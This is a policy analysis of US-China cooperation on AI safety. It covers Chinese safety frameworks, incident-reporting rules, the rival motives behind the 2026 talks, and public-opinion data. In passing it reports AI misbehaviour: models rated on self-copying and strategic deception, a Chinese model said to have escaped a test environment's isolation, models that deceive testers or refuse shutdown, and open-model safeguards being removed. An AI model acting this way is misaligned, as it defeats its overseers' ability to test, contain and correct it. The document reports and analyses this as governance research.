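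The authorities do not yet have the tests to enforce much of this. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, says in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that there is an urgent need for regular professional testing of models' guardrails, and for tests that look for poisoned training data and hidden flaws in open-source components. His admission deserves some weight because it reflects badly on his own side. Li Yangchun, of a state research institute, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies check the results and regulators inspect a sample.

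Rules on reporting incidents are more developed, though officials did not write them for runaway AI. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and did serious damage, the hospital would probably have to report it, whatever the cause. A developer whose model merely deceived its testers would probably have nothing to report, because no network was harmed. Beijing might learn quickly of an attack inside China and pass the news through the incident channel, but it could miss the earlier warning signs.

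### An association, some pledges and their test results

Scientists worried about extreme risks did much to found the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI. They can test models and advise officials, and the association gives foreign safety institutes someone to talk to. Neither the association nor the American institute can order a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

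Companies have also made promises. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed a pledge organised by an industry alliance to create safety teams and to test models by attacking them as an enemy might. Far more Chinese companies joined this pledge than the one in Seoul, but there is no penalty for breaking it.

The most detailed Chinese test results come from a study that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. The researchers sorted Chinese and foreign models into green, yellow and red zones, where red meant that a developer should suspend work or withdraw the model. No model reached the red zone. Most were rated green on self-copying and strategic deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were rated yellow.

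Those results describe models that are now old. HK01 reports that in July 2026 Concordia AI published findings from monitoring 47 frontier models worldwide. Concordia AI found models that could discover software flaws by themselves, and early signs of self-improvement that could produce unexpected behaviour. It also warned that AI was shortening research cycles from years to days, which leaves people much less time to check each new system.

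A month later, researchers said that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from the Beijing company Moonshot, had got round the isolation of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not answer Reuters' request for comment. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. She was evidently worried about this kind of behaviour, but Outlook India doesn't report that she mentioned Moonshot or announced any action against it.

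### Powerful models, free to download

Chinese policy on open-weight models is the best available test of whether Beijing will give something up to reduce the danger of losing control of AI. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers and change it. If the company later finds that the model resists shutdown, it can switch off its own copies and publish a warning, but it can't recall the downloaded copies.

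Framework 3.0 acknowledges that people can remove, weaken or get round the safeguards of open-source models, and that developers cannot repair every copy. The government still encourages companies to publish such models. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in July 2026 that Chinese open-source models had made AI much cheaper, the Hong Kong news service etnet reported. In September, Xi proposed an open-source AI initiative at the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and said China would lead in building a BRICS open-source community.

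There is a reasonable safety argument for this policy. Outsiders can inspect an open model, whereas users of a closed one have to trust its maker, a lack of transparency which the framework lists as a weakness too. Open models can also help security teams that need a tool immediately. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July attack because more restricted American models had been less useful.

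But inspecting an open model doesn't make it possible to recall it. A government that feared loss of control above all could let companies publish most models and hold back only those that performed worst on tests for self-copying or deception. China has no known rule of this kind. Open models also bring China users abroad. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng recommends using subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI. Di is a scholar, not a government spokesman, but the commercial and diplomatic benefits he describes would be hard for Beijing to give up.

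Chinese authorities can delay AI products when they want to. In 2023, companies held back chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its rules on generative AI. Those rules were largely about content, such as requiring chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and were made mainly to protect political control. Beijing has not imposed a comparable delay over concern that developers might lose control of AI.

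### Whose opinion changed?

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in August 2024 that concern about AI safety was spreading quickly from a few scientists to the Chinese elite. He cited warnings by eminent computer scientists such as Andrew Yao and the Third Plenum decision a month earlier.

The texts published since then mostly support him. They described the danger as a future possibility in 2024, devoted a principle to it in 2025 and included observed behaviour by 2026. Self-copying and power seeking were also among the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing six months before the first framework, although the drafters could have found both ideas in the wider research literature. Officials continued this work through the tariff war of 2025, when the two governments held no talks on AI, so they weren't writing only to please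 Washington.

The frameworks are limited evidence that China's leaders worry about loss of control, because the experts who helped draft them may have persuaded one another without persuading the leadership. OhmyNews reports that TC260 organised 26 research institutes, universities and companies to draft the third framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) take the second as a sign of growing concern about loss of control, but they distinguish the views of technical experts and policy advisers from the Party's long-standing focus on controlling content.

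Other accounts start from what the leadership wants, and one of these focuses on the security of the state and the Party. In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He was describing American tools that an enemy might use, not AI that nobody controls. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society similarly writes that Beijing first suspected Mythos was hype or an excuse to restrict access, then began to worry that American companies could keep such models for themselves while Chinese networks stayed exposed.

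Lee also thinks Beijing will regulate and promote agents at the same time because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology combined the two aims in a January 2026 report, arguing that industry can grow well only if it builds an "*anquan* core" into the "flywheel" of development. Treating safety as a condition of growth gives officials a reason to make agents reliable whether or not they fear for human survival.

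A third motive is diplomatic standing. In July 2026, Xi told a Shanghai conference that governing AI should be a global effort (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*), while also promoting China's new AI cooperation organisation. In an October speech, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for AI to stay under human control and for developing countries to have a greater role (Lianhe Zaobao). It is easy for China to endorse a principle that nobody opposes, and doing so helps it look responsible, especially when the United States rejects global rules.

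These motives explain many of China's choices, but not all of its texts. A government interested only in censorship would not need to know whether a model hides its abilities from testers, and one interested only in prestige could have stopped at endorsing the principle of human control. Sheehan is probably right about the experts and regulators. The evidence for a similar change among the top leaders is weaker, because Xi's words are vaguer and he has kept promoting open models. He seems to accept the experts' warnings as far as they are compatible with rapid growth and strong state oversight.

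### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

Dario Amodei's 12 September essay calling for slower AI development prompted a public response from China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" the next day. The essay was a poor test of Chinese views on safety because Amodei wanted China to help slow the global pace but also wanted the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China. He also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

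On 14 September 2026, a Reuters journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the proposed slowdown and the alleged danger of a Chinese advantage. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*). An English reader could easily conclude that Beijing thought the warnings about AI were exaggerated.

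The Chinese wording, which etnet published that day, is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". That could equally describe warnings about AI or warnings about China, and the question had covered both. The same day, TC260 published its framework, which describes models that refuse to shut down, so Chinese authorities were hardly dismissing the technical danger.

Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify, and also asked whether AI might help someone make biological weapons. In the reply published on 15 September, Guo no longer spoke of fear-mongering. He said that AI's "incredible speed" made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and stop AI from getting out of control. He also promised to prevent "abuse and misuse", but did not address biological weapons directly. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he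 concluded that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main forum.

The second answer is stronger evidence of concern than the first is of indifference, because the ministry had time to prepare the second and chose to mention loss of control. But the subject was the speed of AI development, and Guo offered safeguards and multilateral governance instead. A UN process would take years and give many countries a say, while the decision to slow down would rest mainly with the United States and China.

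Beijing soon showed that it could accept talks outside the United Nations. On 28 September, after the Washington summit, a journalist asked whether the new dialogue and incident channel were closer to the American approach than to China's. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* reports that Guo repeated the case for the United Nations but said China was also willing to talk with the United States directly. Guo did not say in either of his mid-September answers whether China would slow its own AI development if the United States did the same.

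## Could other motives explain the cooperation just as well?

Other motives explain most of the cooperation at least as well as fear of losing control of AI does, though no single one explains all of it. The main candidates are fear of what criminals and terrorists could do with AI, the wish to avoid an accidental war, the trade truce, competition for standing in global governance, and the bargaining value of the talks. A government can have several of these at once. To tell them apart, we have to ask what we would expect to see if each motive were at work that we would not expect from fear of losing control.

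### Five rival explanations

Governments that mainly feared misuse by non-state actors would talk about who can get powerful models, and they would start talking when a new tool for attackers appeared. This is largely what happened in the spring of 2026. After Mythos appeared, Treasury officials signalled that Trump and Xi would discuss "security and threats from nonstate actors", according to Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* Trump's domestic policy had a similar emphasis. In June he issued an executive order and memorandum on AI security, which Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao works, describes as concerned particularly with cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use.

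But if the United States and China feared misuse above all, they would also help each other defend against it, and they have not. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic let a group of organisations use Mythos to repair their own systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese organisations, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. China kept encouraging companies to publish models that anyone, including criminals, can download. Fear of misuse also can't explain the promises about nuclear weapons and military decisions, because those promises restrain governments, not criminals.

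If the motive was to avoid accidental war, we would expect agreements about weapons, false alarms and crisis communications, even from governments that thought AI would always be easy to control. The Lima statement and the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen both fit this well. Plans to share methods for testing civilian models fit less well, as does the choice of treasury and trade officials to lead the AI talks. Kitsch Liao told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Governments that worried mainly about such a war would presumably have worked these out early, although they may have done so in secret.

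If AI talks mainly served the trade truce, they would take place at trade meetings, require few concessions and follow the truce's calendar instead of news about AI. The 2026 talks mostly fit this pattern. Paul Triolo writes in DigiChina's forum that the central purpose of the May summit was to reaffirm the two sides' pledge, made in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, to avoid major escalations, especially over chips and rare earths. In the same forum, the sociologist Junmin Wang describes the new boards of trade and investment as a way to stop either side from arbitrarily destroying the truce. An AI dialogue could serve the same purpose. When Bessent spoke about AI on 10 November, he also discussed tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American farm products, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

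The timing counts against this explanation. The truce was about six months old when Trump went to Beijing, and the two governments had held no official AI talks in that time. Officials began exploring an emergency channel only after Mythos. The truce may explain why the presidents wanted agreements to announce, but it doesn't explain why AI became one of the subjects. Early 2027 may offer a better test, because if the truce lapses in January and the AI talks continue, the talks did not depend on it.

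Governments competing for standing need an audience, so they would be expected to announce broad principles, argue over names and take their own proposals to other countries. Beijing and Washington have done all three. China has its AI cooperation organisation, and someone at a G7 meeting in 2026 suggested an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. Both sides also speak of the duties of great powers. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent argues that the two countries should show how major powers can combine competition with responsible leadership. Experts interviewed for People's Daily Online's *AI for good* call cooperation on AI a responsibility of major countries.

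However, a wish for standing gives a government little reason to want a private line for admitting accidents. It also fits Beijing better than Trump's Washington, which voted almost alone against the members of the UN's AI panel. The explanation is hard to refute because China gains standing both by taking AI issues to the United Nations and by negotiating with the United States as an equal.

The last explanation is that the talks are useful for bargaining, in Beijing's case for access to chips. Chinese officials would then tie progress on AI safety to export controls and hold back when the controls tightened. They did bring up the controls in Geneva in 2024, but the evidence from 2026 fits this explanation less well. Lawder reported during the May summit that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals,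 so they were probably not part of his AI talks. Lizzi Lee writes in the DigiChina forum that Beijing had deliberately delayed earlier purchases because officials disagreed about whether the chips would deepen China's dependence. China also went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the new chip rule. It might still be bargaining for better chips than the H200, or just to avoid more restrictions.

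If Washington's motive were to secure its lead, American officials would propose limits that held China back more than the United States. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants something like this. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as favouring agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Trump's officials are not known to have proposed any such limits. They protect the lead with chip rules, which they can change without asking Beijing.

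### Which commitments fit which motive

In the table, "strong" means the motive would lead us to expect that particular step, "partial" means it is compatible with the step, and "weak" means it gives little reason for the step. A dash means the trade truce did not yet exist. The ratings are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change some of them.

| Step | Loss of control | Misuse | Accidental war | Trade truce | Standing | Bargaining |
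|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Strong | Strong | Weak | — | Strong | Weak |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Partial | Partial | Partial | — | Partial | Strong |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Partial | Weak | Strong | — | Partial | Weak |
| AI dialogue, agreed May and September 2026 | Partial | Strong | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak |
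| Military understanding, November 2026 (reported by Bessent) | Partial | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |

Fear of losing control has no "weak" in its column, mostly because the commitments are so vague. A promise to discuss "risks" is compatible with almost any danger. Its only "strong" is for Bletchley, where fear of misuse and the wish for standing are also rated "strong". In four of the six rows, the only "strong" rating goes to a rival motive.

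No rival motive explains every row of the table well either. Explaining the whole record would take at least two or three of them, and an account that combines several motives can also include fear of losing control. The table also leaves out what each government did at home. China's third safety framework and the December additions to the White House accord fit concern about loss of control much better than anything in the table does, but neither required the other country to do anything.

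### The incident channel in detail

Each motive, if it had been the only one, would have produced a somewhat different channel.

Officials who feared misuse would want warnings about attackers, whichever country's model they were using. Bessent's version, in which each government reports incidents involving its own models, would cover a gang's theft of an American model, but it would not require Chinese police to tell Washington that they had found a gang preparing to attack American banks with an American model.

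If the presidents had worried only about accidental war, they would have needed a narrower channel. It would have covered only incidents the other country might mistake for an attack, and it would have had to reach people who could stop a retaliation. Bessent's stated aim of preventing misunderstandings fits this motive well. But the presidents could have used the military crisis lines they discussed at the same summit for such AI incidents. A separate AI channel suggests they wanted it to cover more.

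Officials who feared losing control of AI would want to hear when a model escapes or resists shutdown, even if nobody is harmed and nothing crosses a border, because a harmless escape can be an early sign of a worse one. They would also want the country where it happened to contain the system. Neither government's published text requires such reporting or containment.

If the governments wanted the channel to support the truce or to look responsible, they could announce it and leave the details for later. The channel was still not working in mid-November, which is consistent with those motives, but seven weeks is not long to set one up. If China wanted the channel for bargaining, it might suspend it to protest American actions, as it did with nuclear arms control talks in 2024. There are no reports that it did so after the November chip rule, but this doesn't rule out a bargaining motive,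 because the channel was not yet running.

The rules for the channel will reveal much more about the governments' motives than the announced decision to have one. In an invented example, fear of accidental war would have led the governments to agree on a channel 80% of the time, and fear of losing control 60% of the time. Someone who began by thinking these two motives equally likely, and who ignored all the others, should then lower the probability of fear of losing control from 50% to about 43%. The governments might also agree to report every escape from a test environment, however harmless. If fear of losing control would produce that rule half the time and fear of accidental war only 5% of the time, the probability would rise to about 88%.

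### Where the two countries' concerns overlap

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared what the two countries say about AI at home. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and legal scholars. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or kind of rule they discussed. Two of the researchers then rated each overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. They did not calculate how often their readers agreed, so the results depend a good deal on the team's judgement.

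The two countries' documents overlapped strongly on whether AI systems work reliably and whether users can find out how they work. They overlapped moderately on dangerous capabilities, which included both help with weapons and self-copying. But the researchers found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about AI that acts autonomously, copies itself or evades human control, dangers that Americans discussed much more. The two countries could also think differently about the same subject. When a Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, it treated that information as a kind of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order addressed how much more an AI model would help someone build a weapon than the internet already does.

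In early 2024, loss of control was one of the less promising subjects for official talks. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep models from non-state actors, and the 2026 talks began with similar subjects. Their comparison is now out of date for both countries. Much of the American evidence came from Biden's order, which has since been revoked, and China's three safety frameworks all came after the comparison was written. A new comparison might well show more about loss of control in Chinese government documents than in American ones.

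Comparisons of experts are less systematic. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compiled public statements and found that experts in both countries shared an understanding of some concrete dangers, although Chinese discussion also covered content that might subvert the state. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a survey of AI experts in both countries about the risks and the best remedies. It predicts that many answers would be contradictory for now, with no clear majority, but that opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent.

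Even where two rivals share a concern, joint work on it may be dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers the risks that cooperation could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage. It assesses four kinds of research for these risks, relying on argument and past cases rather than experiments.

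| Kind of work | Example | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims | Showing how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a rival hides a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country shapes the standard to favour its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | A computing centre for safety research | A partner uses it to build harmful systems |
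| Methods for evaluating models | Tests of hacking ability | A way to bring out a model's full ability helps a rival to improve its own |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. This is encouraging for the incident channel, because the governments could agree on what counts as an incident without opening their models to each other. It is less encouraging for Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release. Testers want to see the best a model can do, and the techniques they use to draw this out can also make the model more useful. For example, researchers found that models solved many problems better when told to "think step by step", and some developers now build that instruction into their products. Officials could still begin with general testing methods and leave out anything related to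 hacking or weapons.

Bucknall and colleagues also describe an unusually clear case of cooperation to prevent accidents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Americans benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets. A comparable step today would be for the United States or China to give the other a method for keeping AI agents inside a test environment. Neither government is known to have done so.

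### Does a shared danger raise public support for cooperation?

No known large published experiment has tested whether Americans or Chinese people become more willing to cooperate with the other country after being told that losing control of AI would endanger both. The closest is an American experiment from January 2019.

In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers told all participants that an AI arms race with China was beginning. One group then read a short article urging the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead. Another read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a third read a similar warning with an appeal by the physicist Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people. All participants then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate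 with China even if this meant giving up some advantages.

The articles did little to change people's views, except that Musk's warning reduced support for more military investment, by 27% according to GovAI. Hawking's appeal, which was closer to the common-threat message, had no clear effect. People's answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so many saw no conflict between arming against China and cooperating with it. The danger in this experiment was war, but when the researchers asked separately where the two countries might cooperate, people thought it most likely on giving AI systems the right values, with an average estimate of 48%.

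A newer study covers both countries but addresses a different question. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including more than 2,000 each in China and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Their choices showed how much each feature mattered to them.

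In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People in five of the countries surveyed preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Across the whole sample, people who thought AI was riskier put more weight on safety, while support for international rules was stronger among those who already favoured international cooperation in general. Fear of AI may therefore make people want more safety without making them want to pursue it with other countries. The survey did not cover cooperation between the United States and China in particular.

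American polls suggest a possible reason. In a poll of 2,702 registered voters, most preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). But America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. So voters may accept slower AI at home and still doubt that China would slow down too. This is the same trust problem found in the race models, and a stronger warning about AI would not solve it.

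### Opening, tactic or threat to the American lead?

Analysts who see an opening in the 2026 talks think that China has changed. Singer argues that the two governments can now have a conversation that was impossible in 2024. He notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his own company's. Singer would start with how to test models, much as carmakers crash-test cars. He would not trade chips for promises about safety, and he considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. Xiao, writing from the Chinese side, warns in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that treating China only as a strategic rival leaves less room to work on shared risks.

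Even the optimists disagree about how much to attempt. Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious. They want regular exchanges between technical experts, without concessions from either side. They borrow Matt Sheehan's word "parallel" to describe an approach in which each country acts for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned.

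The parallel approach is easier to start, and it may improve both countries' tests. But it doesn't help in a race where a country will hold back only if its rival does too. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out making one country's restraint conditional on the other's, at least until the two sides trust each other more.

Sceptics think that Beijing uses safety talks as a tactic, and Geneva is their best evidence. They also fear that talks could shrink the American lead, because exchanging testing methods could help Chinese developers and the hope of a good summit could delay chip controls. Trump suggested that such a delay had happened at the Commerce Department. McGuire wants tighter controls to keep the lead as large as possible. But he says they would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", and like Singer he would keep chips out of the talks. He and Singer disagree mainly over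 whether American negotiators should try to constrain Chinese AI.

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that cooperation on AI governance did not survive the political freeze "in any policy sense", although researchers from the two countries still met, for instance at Fudan University in March 2026. The Chinese outlet People's Daily Online accuses some American companies and politicians of inventing stories about China's AI industry to put up barriers to cooperation.

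The charge that the talks were a tactic fits those of 2024 better than those of 2026, since China kept talking after Washington tightened its controls. A government can also use talks tactically and still worry about their subject. The risk to the American lead looks small so far, because the two sides are not known to have exchanged technical methods and Washington added a major chip rule during the talks. If the experts start to compare tests of hacking ability, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

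### Do warnings about AI feed the race?

Some critics go further and say that warnings about powerful AI make cooperation less likely. Anyone who warns that AI could soon overpower humanity also tells governments that whoever controls it will have enormous power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) comes close to this argument. It notes that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but says that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. Xiao similarly writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race changes how policymakers and the public in both countries understand their relationship.

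RAND's race model shows when the charge would be right. In the earlier example with the smaller loss, racing against a cautious rival brought an expected gain of 2 and a shared loss of 1, so racing was the better choice. If a warning convinces leaders that AI is twice as valuable and twice as dangerous, the figures become 4 and 2, and they still race. If it convinces them that AI is three times as dangerous but only a quarter more valuable, the figures become 2.5 and 3, and restraint is stable. A warning can therefore encourage either racing or restraint, depending on how much it raises leaders' estimates of AI's value and danger.

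There is a little evidence on each side. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33% after people considered that China might become the world leader. But that question was about China's lead, not losing control. In GovAI's experiment, the article urging Americans to stay ahead of China had little effect, while Musk's warning made people less keen on military AI. The respondents in both studies were members of the public, not officials.

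Those who give the warnings can also reply that the race began before the public warnings of 2023, since the chip controls are older. Roussel and colleagues argue that rising concern about uncontrolled AI gives countries more room to cooperate, though they concede it does not necessarily change policy. Silence would also have drawbacks. If Anthropic had kept quiet about what Mythos could do, banks would have had less reason to hurry their repairs, and the two governments might not have resumed talks in May.

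The charge is strongest when the same person warns about both AI and China, as Amodei did in his September essay. Readers in Beijing could easily take such a warning as a plan to hold China back.
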